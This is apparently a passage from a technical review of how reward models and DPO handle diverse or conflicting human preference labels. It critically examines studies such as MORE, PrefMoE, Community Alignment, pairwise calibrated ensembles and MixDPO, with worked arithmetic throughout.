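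(probability that all choose A) / (probability that all choose B) = e^(sum of score differences)

If three people on a panel of five prefer A by 2 points and the other two prefer B by 4, A's total advantage is 6 − 8 = −2 points. The panel is therefore about seven times as likely to agree unanimously on B as on A, so unanimous votes tend to favor the response with the higher average score. But fewer than two such panels in 1,000 would be unanimous, and the developer would have to discard the labels from all the others.

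The researchers prove that with more than three groups, any consistent loss must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. The theorem applies to methods that train the language model directly on the labels, as DPO does, using a loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the responses' probabilities before and after tuning. A developer can avoid this restriction by training a reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with the average. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to know the groups and have enough labels from each.

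The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF prompts and responses with simulated labels. One group preferred long responses, another short ones, and a third medium-length ones. An ordinary reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO matched it on 67.4%. Using only unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%.

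The improvement required extra labels, which the comparison does not account for. For each pair, the researchers repeatedly sampled labels from all three groups until the labels agreed, while the ordinary methods got one label per pair. The ordinary methods might have done better with the same total number of labels. The pooled reward model also ranked nearly nine in ten pairs correctly, so pooling preserved most of the ranking, at least with these simulated groups.

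### Mixing five datasets

Developers also pool whole datasets, which can differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, using five sources: the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, OASST1 (from the OpenAssistant project), WebGPT (answers written with the help of a web browser) and a set of comparisons between summaries. They took 40,000 training examples from each source, repeating some examples from the two smallest. They trained one reward model on each source and another on all five together.

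The table compares the mixed model with the single-source models, each tested on its own source. Accuracy is the average over the five test sets. Zeng and colleagues designed the MORE method to improve mixed training.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy: single source | Accuracy: mixed | Accuracy: MORE | Calibration error: single source | Calibration error: mixed | Calibration error: MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
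| 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.1% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 7 billion | 69.3% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 13 billion | 71.5% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

Mixing preferences lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 3 points but made little difference to the two largest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models with enough capacity can accommodate diverse preferences while smaller ones struggle. This is plausible, but the two smaller models come from the Pythia family and the two larger ones from Llama 2, so the change between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters could partly reflect differences between the families.

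The small loss at 13 billion parameters may not be real. The five single-source accuracies that Zeng and colleagues list at that size average 70.9%, not 71.5%, which would make the two methods equal. Their single-source accuracy on WebGPT is 67.07% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

At 7 billion parameters, the clearest gain is on WebGPT, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.0%. Averaged over the other sources, the mixed model is about 0.4 points worse than the single-source models. WebGPT is also the smallest source, with 17,106 distinct training examples and 901 test pairs. If the two accuracies were independent, the gain would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a range of two standard errors either side would run from roughly 0.5 to 9 points. Even if the gain is real, it could have come from the extra examples rather than their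 diversity.

Calibration was worse under mixing at every model size. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the gap in calibration error between the mixed and single-source models widened from 0.024 to 0.029, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss. Zeng and colleagues take the slight fall in the mixed model's error as more evidence that larger models cope better, but the single-source models' error fell more.

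Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect of diverse preferences depends on both the amount of data and model size. But they did not vary the amount of data while keeping diversity fixed. They trained on two, three, four and five sources with 40,000 examples from each, so every added source also made the dataset larger. The study therefore can't show how much data a mixed model needs. Its reward models are also small and old by current standards, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

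Averaging the scores of the five single-source models gave an accuracy of between 53% and 58%, not far above guessing and much worse than training one model on the mixture. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the sources. The models' scores also had very different spreads, so models with larger scores could dominate the average. This is a practical case of the problem of comparing scores between people, because an average is useful only if a point means roughly the same thing in each model.

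### How MORE reweights the sources

In MORE (multi-objective reward learning), Zeng and colleagues treat each source as a combination of preferences that all sources share and a "reward drift" specific to that source. They aim to train a single reward model mainly on the shared part.

Each training batch contains the same number of examples from every source. The algorithm calculates a gradient for each source, which is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly alter the loss on that source's examples. It then chooses nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible, and uses these weights to combine the losses and update the model. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues choose the weights using only the gradients of the model's last layer.

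For illustration, suppose there are two sources and two parameters. The sources' gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so they disagree about the first parameter and agree about the second. Equal weights give an update along (1, 1), which changes the first parameter in the direction favoured by the source with the larger gradient. MORE gives the sources weights of 0.25 and 0.75:

0.25 × (3, 1) + 0.75 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1)

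The conflicting changes cancel, and the model learns only what both sources support.

On the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, MORE cut the 7-billion-parameter reward model's calibration error from 0.028 to 0.014, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. To test whether this improved a language model, Zeng and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it on the response that the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with MORE's scores in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary mixed reward model's scores in 32%, and the rest were ties. Results with smaller reward models were similar.

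MORE still gives each response one score, so it can't satisfy both sides of a contested pair. It can reduce their effect on training if the two sides come from different sources, but otherwise it pools them as before. MORE is therefore a way to find common ground between datasets, but a developer who wants to serve people with opposite preferences needs a diversity-aware method.

### Lower accuracy without a worse model

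Diverse labels can lower a model's measured performance simply by being harder to predict. For example, in a simulation for *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model score responses while playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Another model then learned to predict these scores from the ratings of ten automated judges.

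The predictions explained 57.5% of the variation in the labels when each label came from a randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when each label was the average of all 14 characters' scores. With randomly chosen characters, the predictor had no information about which one had given a label, so its accuracy was subject to the same kind of limit as a single prediction for annotators who disagree.

### Filtering for large, consistent differences

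One way to handle disagreement is to remove it from the training data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that reward models learn better from pairs in which one response is clearly preferable, and from datasets in which the strength of preference varies little between pairs.

They assume that each pair has one probability, p, that an annotator will choose the response that the label records as preferred. If p is 0.7, an ideal loss would give a weight of 0.7 to that choice and 0.3 to the opposite one. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the usual loss gives the recorded choice a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues calculate the average squared difference between the two losses as

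error = [Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E(d²)

where E(p) and Var(p) are the average and variance of p across pairs, and d is the difference between the reward model's scores. The first factor is smaller when p is close to 1 and similar for all pairs. Estimating p with repeated labels would be expensive: by their calculation, an evenly divided pair would need 97 labels to estimate p to within 10 points with 95% confidence.

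They instead train an initial reward model on all the data and use it to calculate the absolute score difference for each pair, which they call the preference difference. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences.

The derivation multiplies the two factors, which is correct only if p and d are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues calculate p as the logistic function of d. The exact error for one pair is then ((1 − p) × d)². This is zero when the scores are equal, peaks at about 0.078 when they differ by 1.3, and falls to 0.005 when they differ by 4. Pairs with nearly equal scores therefore contribute almost no error, so the formula is no reason to remove them first.

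The experimental results are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, used them to tune three language models, and had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the win rates, taking each method's best result from several filtering levels.

| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
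|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering also helped DPO, raising its win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Each win rate in the table comes from 512 comparisons, so Open Llama's 5-point gain could be due to chance. The other two models' gains of about 10 points are harder to attribute to chance. Choosing the best filtering level after seeing the results makes the gains look larger, but the random subsets had the same advantage and did worse.

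It is less clear why filtering helped. Reward models trained on filtered data were about as accurate on the test set as those trained on random subsets, but they scored higher on what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the recorded choice. They were more confident without being right more often, which might have given the language model a clearer signal during tuning but doesn't show that they captured people's preferences better.

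The main objection is to giving each pair a single probability, p. If everybody shares the same p, disagreement is chance variation around it, and a pair with a small preference difference contains little information. But p will also be near 0.5 when people hold strong opposite preferences. In the 60/40 illustration, everybody prefers one response by at least 2 points, yet the pooled model scores the responses only 0.14 apart. The average difference in the unfiltered data for the three models was between 1.1 and 1.3, so filtering would probably remove this pair early.

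Lin and colleagues tested their measure by asking GPT-4 to compare the responses in 512 pairs, 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times in more than half of cases. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, it did so in fewer than 40%. This is evidence that GPT-4's judgements are less certain when the differences are small. But asking one model the same question repeatedly can't show whether people with different tastes would consistently give opposite answers.

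The researchers also found that performance fell when they filtered too heavily. They suggest that the reward model learned an overly simple set of preferences from the remaining data. Filtering may still suit a developer who wants one model that follows widely shared standards of safety and helpfulness, but it is a poor choice for learning how users differ because it removes the evidence before training.

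### More annotators, the same number of pairs

A researcher can isolate the effect of adding annotators by increasing their number while keeping the number of labelled pairs fixed. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robots. People recruited through crowdsourcing compared short sequences of robot movement. The researchers trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators and used each reward model to train a robot controller.

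PrefMoE has four scoring components called experts (MoE stands for "mixture of experts"), which are parts of a neural network, not expert annotators. For each movement sequence, another component, the router, sets the weight of each expert's score. With only one expert, the method becomes PrefMMT, an ordinary pooled model with the same basic design.

With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT performed almost equally well on six running and hopping tasks. As the number of annotators rose, PrefMMT's performance fell sharply while PrefMoE's stayed nearly constant. With 100 annotators, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 and PrefMMT 77.4 on a standard scale for these tasks. PrefMoE's extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gap, because they gave it almost no advantage with 10 annotators.

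Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts learned different standards of judgement. For example, they suggest that on one hopping task, one expert specialised in stability and another in forward movement. But the router receives only the movement sequence, not the labeller's identity, so PrefMoE must give each sequence one score even if two people would give opposite labels to the same pair. It can learn that different criteria matter in different situations, but it can't match those criteria to the people who hold them.

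PrefMoE may also simply tolerate wrong labels better than PrefMMT. When the researchers reversed an additional 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original performance and PrefMMT kept 74%. More annotators could have brought more careless labels as well as more varied preferences, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The scores also measure how well the robot completed its task, not how many annotators would approve of its movements. On a running task, most people probably want roughly the same thing, so adding annotators could easily make the labels less consistent without adding a useful new goal. Yuan and colleagues also report their results inconsistently, writing that PrefMMT narrowly beat PrefMoE on a medium-sized maze when their table gives PrefMoE 65.1 and PrefMMT 60.4. The experiment is good evidence that adding annotators can harm a pooled model when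 the number of pairs is fixed, but weaker evidence about what a language model would gain by learning how annotators differ.

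## When has diverse preference data improved a model?

Four recent studies report that diverse preference data, or a better way of using it, improved a model. The best-controlled gain came from giving annotators more varied responses to judge. None of the four shows that recruiting more varied annotators helps by itself, because the researchers compared one group with another, let the amount of data change, or kept the same annotators and changed the training method.

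### Ratings from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether it matters who rates a language model's responses. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 5,475 ratings of each quality across 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from an "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual safety filtering. For some responses, the researchers told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy.

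Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, though Ali and colleagues describe this as rating responses 18% less toxic. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, which would raise 50% to 59%, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that is the figure for sensitivity.) Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

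The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for each of the groups being compared. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'.

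The groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain these differences. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the trained model. But Ali and colleagues never compared a mixed group with a uniform group of the same size, so they didn't test whether diversity helps. They also scored every model by GPT-4o-mini's standard rather than asking liberals and conservatives which model they preferred. Each group might have preferred the one trained on its own ratings.

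The effects were also small compared with those of the training method. In another experiment, on data that combined toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to a prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues' most striking result comes from training models on all participants' toxicity ratings and comparing five ways of handling disagreement. One version of the dataset kept every rating, including contradictory ones. Another gave each response its average rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. The other three used the most common rating (with ties broken at random), one person's rating, or only ratings everybody agreed on. The label counts in the table are illustrative calculations from the published totals.

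| Version of the dataset | Change in toxicity score | Toxicity labels left |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries meaningful information and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority views.

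However, the five versions contained different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so requiring full consensus removed most of the dataset. DPO also needs pairs, each with a higher-rated and a lower-rated response, and Ali and colleagues don't report how many pairs each version contained. If both responses in a pair needed unanimous ratings, full consensus would have left very few pairs. The full-consensus version's poor result could be entirely due to lack of data. The version with all the ratings had about three times as many labels as the majority version, so comparing those two doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of size.

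Averaging the ratings is a more useful comparison because, like the majority version, it leaves one label per response. It did almost as well as keeping all the ratings, so most of the benefit didn't require conflicting labels.

Ordinary noise reduction could explain this pattern. Each response had an average of 3.1 raters, who chose from five ratings. When two raters disagree, or three all give different ratings, there is no majority and the label is a random pick. This may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Averaging uses every rating, so one careless or unusual rating affects the label less. It would improve the labels even if all the disagreement came from mistakes and guesses.

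Another experiment suggests that finer labels help. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three categories and 0.198 when they used only "agree" and "disagree". But the two-category version left out the neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

It is also unclear whether a less toxic model serves a diverse population better. The participants disagreed about what was toxic, but GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all the answers. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, which supports using it to measure toxicity but not how well a model represents different people. The gain in this experiment probably came from using more of the ratings. To test whether varied raters contributed, the researchers would have to change the mix of people while keeping the number of training pairs and the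 number of ratings per response fixed.

### Responses too similar to reveal a preference

Even a very varied group of annotators can't teach a model about their differences if the responses they compare don't differ in ways they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model writes only secular answers, annotators never choose between the two, and the dataset won't record this difference.

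Suppose a religious annotator scores a spiritual answer 2 points above a secular one, and a non-religious annotator does the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the religious annotator chooses the spiritual answer 88% of the time and the non-religious annotator chooses it 12% of the time. If both answers are secular and equally good, each annotator chooses at random, and recruiting a thousand more religious annotators wouldn't change this.

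To find out how often the problem occurs, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used two dimensions of values from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

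The researchers prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Two responses represented opposite ends of a dimension, and the third fell in between. Participants chose among these and a fourth response that Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, had written without special instructions. Participants' choices varied widely on both dimensions in every country.

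The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the region the models covered. This comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the main analysis left out cases where participants chose Llama's ordinary response. It also relies on a GPT-4o judge, which classified 80% to 91% of the prepared responses correctly, depending on the language and dimension.

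Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt, so the researchers also counted how often a set of four included each kind of value. With ordinary sampling, where a model writes each response independently, only 15% of sets had a traditional response and 30% had a survival one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help. It can vary the wording without changing the secular advice.

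### Negatively correlated sampling

The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, which means that including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to appear in it. They prompt one model to write four responses together and to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional response and 53% included a survival one. An annotator who judged 20 sets would therefore see a traditional response in about 12 of them instead of 3.

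To test whether this helps training, the researchers built three datasets from the opening prompts in PRISM. The first used responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently, the second used the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and the third used responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated with negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge then labelled all three datasets separately for each of the four values, choosing, for example, the response closer to tradition.

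They used each dataset to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and had the same judge compare the adapted models with the originals. They tried DPO, GRPO, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and putting ten examples in the prompt. With either of the ordinary datasets, including the one sampled from 21 models, the fine-tuned models won close to 50% of comparisons, as they would by chance. They won about 70% to 90% with the negatively correlated dataset, which came from asking a single model for varied responses.

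Training towards secular and self-expression values also improved, even though the ordinary datasets already contained many such responses. This makes sense because a preference label compares two responses, so if both are secular, the label is not evidence of a preference for secular answers.

The gain in this experiment, which was better controlled than most on diversity, clearly came from more varied responses. The judge replaced the human annotators and applied one value at a time, so the gain could not have come from variety among annotators. The prompts were also the same, and the same model wrote the responses in two of the datasets.

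The size of the gain is less certain. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so a model could score better partly by learning features that GPT-4o associates with a value. On 120 PRISM comparisons, GPT-4o matched the hand labels 85.8% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78.3% for survival and self-expression. All three datasets had the same judge, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. But a model asked for diverse values may write unusually obvious examples of each, which are easier to label and imitate. Human annotators, who also care about accuracy, length and tone, would probably give a weaker signal.

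This result may also help explain why removing similar pairs made little difference to Shen and colleagues' larger reward models. They measured similarity in general, and two responses can have very different wording without differing in the values they express. Here, the responses differed on the particular values the model was supposed to learn.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators saw three responses written to differ from one another and one ordinary Llama response. They then wrote their own messages for the remaining turns. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

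The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM by the researchers' count. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so their disagreement can be measured, which is rarely possible with PRISM.

These features make Community Alignment a better dataset for studying differences between people. But the large improvement in win rates came from the experiment with PRISM prompts and an automated judge. The result supports the way the researchers generated Community Alignment's responses, and doesn't show how much a model gains from the dataset's human annotators.

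### Pairwise calibration

The other two studies kept the annotators and responses fixed and changed how the model learned from them. A pooled reward model can match only one group's preference on a contested pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an ensemble, a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1.

An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, reward models with 60% of the weight should too. The researchers measure departures from this as

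error = average of (ensemble's share for A − annotators' share for A)²

Each reward model votes for one response, and the ensemble's votes should split the same way the annotators' did. This differs from the calibration error used earlier.

If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a single reward model that scores A higher has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two reward models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 have an error of zero if the first scores A higher and the second scores B higher. A developer could tune a separate language model with each reward model, and show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

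The method needs several labels per pair, but not the identity of the annotator who gave each one. It can't recover the real groups of annotators. If people split 60/40 on each of two pairs, the same 60% might be in the majority both times, or only 20% might be in both majorities. An ensemble could match the shares in either case without showing which was true.

### Training the ensemble

Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one at a time, starting each from the same language model with 8 billion parameters:

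1. Train a reward model to match the share of annotators who prefer each response, instead of a single majority label.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's current share for A from the annotators' share. The difference is called the residual.
3. Train another reward model to fit these residuals, so that it concentrates on the pairs that the ensemble gets most wrong.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to make the error on the training data as small as possible.
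5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble has a chosen number of reward models or stops improving on held-out data.

In the 60/40 example, the first reward model votes for A, so the ensemble's share is 1 and the residual is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. The next reward model can't give A a negative probability, but training pushes it towards zero, which is a vote for B. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then match the annotators' split exactly. The procedure is a heuristic, though, and the formula depends on which response is listed first. If B were first, the target for the same pair would be a 60% chance of choosing A.

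Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be enough. If k annotators are chosen at random and their complete preferences are weighted equally, the share of them who prefer A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k around the true share, p. This variance is never more than 1/(4k), so some group of four has an average squared error of at most 0.0625, however many annotators there are. The proof doesn't show how to find such an ensemble, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they use a heuristic.

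### The single-model bound

The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets. They compared the ensembles with a bound on how well any single reward model could do if it voted for one response in each pair. The best such model always votes with the majority, and its error on each pair is the square of the minority's share. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat this bound on prompts outside the training data. Adding more models helped little after about six.

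Such a small number of models was enough because the bound does not allow partial agreement. One reward model can produce only a share of 0 or 1 for each response. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can produce shares of 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, and each added model can double the number of possible shares. Annotators' shares are often coarse too. For example, four votes on a pair can produce only shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

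The same reasoning suggests that the bound is not very demanding. A single Bradley–Terry reward model already gives probabilities, and it could predict 0.6 for A without any help from an ensemble. Even a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair would beat the bound on some datasets. Its error on a pair is (m − 0.5)², where m is the majority's share, and the bound is (1 − m)². Averaged over a dataset, the difference is

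bound − error of always predicting 0.5 = 0.75 − average majority share

The last column of the table applies this formula to Halpern and colleagues' figures. A positive number means that always predicting 0.5 beats the bound.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average judgements per pair | Average majority share | Advantage of always predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | +0.12 |
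| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an ensemble could beat the bound without learning which pairs annotators disagreed on. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries, is more convincing because annotators usually agreed and guessing the same value for every pair does badly. PersonalLLM simulates annotators with ten existing reward models.

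Halpern and colleagues chose this bound because they want a set of language models that each follow one consistent ranking, and a language model tuned strongly towards one reward tends to give the highest-scoring answer, whatever the underlying probabilities. But they could have shown how much of the improvement required an ensemble by training a single reward model on the same vote shares and judging it by its probabilities.

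It is also uncertain how different the resulting language models would be, because the researchers didn't tune any. Instead, they had one language model write 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. The rankings differed, but the selected answers in the printed examples are similar in substance. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five reward models shown scored a cautious, neutral answer highest, and these answers differed mainly in length and emphasis. The similarity may be another effect of similar candidate responses, since a reward model can't select a viewpoint that the language model didn't write.

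The people and the responses stayed the same in this study, so the improvement came from the learner. The study shows that a few reward models can represent a divided population better than a single model that always matches the majority's preferences. It doesn't test whether users would be happier with the result.

### Variation in the strength of preferences

MixDPO keeps a single language model and changes the assumption about how strongly people prefer one response to another. The constant in DPO's formula for the reward is called β, and a high β means that a small difference between two responses makes people choose very consistently. Imai and colleagues treat β as a random quantity, an idea that economists have used since the 1970s to study consumers' choices. Their loss for a label is

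loss = −ln(average over β of σ(β × d))

where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference between the two responses' rewards before multiplying by β. Training adjusts the language model and the distribution of β together. If the distribution narrows to one value, MixDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

Suppose β is always 1 in ordinary DPO, while in MixDPO it is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 half the time. When d is 4, DPO predicts that 98% of labels will favour the better-scoring response, and MixDPO predicts 94%. If a label favours the other response, the loss is 4.0 under DPO and 2.8 under MixDPO, and MixDPO makes less than half as large a correction. Labels that contradict a confident prediction therefore have less effect on the model under MixDPO.

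Imai and colleagues tested two distributions, lognormal and gamma, on PRISM, HH-RLHF and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained two fairly small models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also included a version in which β varied but the distribution stayed fixed during training, which helps to separate the effect of learning the distribution from the effect of having one at all.

They report an overall gain of 11.2 points for Pythia. With 425 test examples from each dataset, the difference between two independent win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a gain of that size in win rate would be hard to attribute to chance. But they tried two distributions and three learning rates, so the result they highlight is probably too high. The win rates are also based on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, which don't represent the different people in the datasets.

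Imai and colleagues look for evidence about those people in the preference margin, the difference between the log probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses. With ordinary DPO, margins tended to be smaller for annotators from less common educational backgrounds in both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM, MixDPO raised Pythia's average margin when every demographic group counted equally, while the average over all comparisons stayed about the same. This suggests that MixDPO helped some smaller groups without greatly harming everyone else.

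But preference margins are hard to compare between the two methods. In the illustration, ordinary DPO needs a difference of 2.7 to predict that 94% of labels will favour a response, whereas MixDPO needs a difference of 4, so a larger margin can represent the same level of agreement. This difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have raised the average margin over all comparisons. The share of each group's labels that the model predicts correctly would be easier to interpret.

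Imai and colleagues used HH-RLHF as the more homogeneous control. They report that MixDPO's gains were largest where the inferred variation in preference strength was greatest, and that the method behaves like ordinary DPO when preferences are homogeneous. This is what one would expect if MixDPO makes use of real differences between people.

This is still weak evidence that diverse annotators caused the gains. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and methods of recording preferences, and HH-RLHF's homogeneity is an assumption. PRISM's slider ratings are noisy, and a method that reacts less to surprising labels would help with careless ratings as well as with real disagreement. MixDPO can't distinguish careless ratings from real disagreement because it doesn't use annotators' identities in training.

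Both distributions also allow only positive values of β, so MixDPO can represent differences in how strongly people prefer A to B, but not disagreement about which is better. It can only treat opposing labels on a contested pair as signs of a weak or inconsistent preference for one side. Its gain, like that of the calibrated ensembles, comes from a better learning method, but it doesn't learn which people prefer which answer.

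## What does diversity among experts add?

A developer might hire several experts instead of one for two reasons. Experts know different things, so when a question has a true answer, such as the safe dose of a drug, one expert can correct another's mistake. Experts may also hold different professional standards. For example, there is no single right answer to how firmly a chatbot should send a distressed user to a doctor, and several psychiatrists will represent more views of good practice than one. Averaging the experts' judgments works well when they make different mistakes about the same fact, but averaging different standards can produce one that none of them accepts.

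### Averaging estimates of a true answer

For numerical estimates, an exact formula describes what averaging achieves:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

As an illustration, suppose the true answer is 60 and three experts estimate 50, 64 and 72. Their average is 62, which has a squared error of 4. The experts' own squared errors are 100, 16 and 144, with an average of 86.67. The squared distances of their estimates from 62 are 144, 4 and 100, with an average of 82.67. The formula then reads

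4 = 86.67 − 82.67

Variance is never negative, so by this measure the average is always at least as accurate as the experts are on average. In this example it is also more accurate than the best of the three experts, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

Although variance is subtracted, more of it helps only if the experts are just as accurate individually. A more extreme estimate usually raises the average squared error as well as the variance. If the third expert says 90 instead of 72, the variance rises to 274.67, but the average squared error rises to 338.67, so the squared error of the average goes from 4 to 64. Three other experts who estimate 64, 68 and 72 are more accurate on average than the original three, with an average squared error of 74.67. But they all guess too high, so their variance is only 10.67 and their average also has a squared error of 64.

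A developer should therefore look for experts who make different mistakes. Three doctors with different training could do better than a hundred who learned the same mistaken rule. If experts are equally accurate and unbiased, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgments of n experts multiplies the expected squared error of a single expert by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. For three experts with a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.47. With a correlation of 0.5, it stays above 0.5 however many experts are added.

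Preference labels are votes, but the same reasoning applies to them when one response is really better. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70% of the time. If a misconception is common enough that each expert is right only 45% of the time, the majority of three independent experts is right 43% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

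### The same arithmetic without a true answer

The formula doesn't apply to values, because it needs a true answer from which to measure the errors. Suppose 50, 64 and 72 are not estimates but describe how directive three psychiatrists want a chatbot to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer can still measure how far any one setting is from what the psychiatrists want:

average squared distance = variance of their standards + (setting − average standard)²

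A setting of 62 makes the last term zero and leaves an average squared distance of 82.67. This variance was subtracted from the error when the psychiatrists were estimating a fact, but here it is the part of their dissatisfaction that no single setting can remove.

Real disagreements often mix facts and values. One psychiatrist may want responses to refer users firmly to a doctor because she expects more of them to go, while another expects them to close the chat. How many users would do each is a factual question, even if nobody has measured it. Better evidence might narrow the disagreement, but the two could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

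### Physicians' agreement in HealthBench

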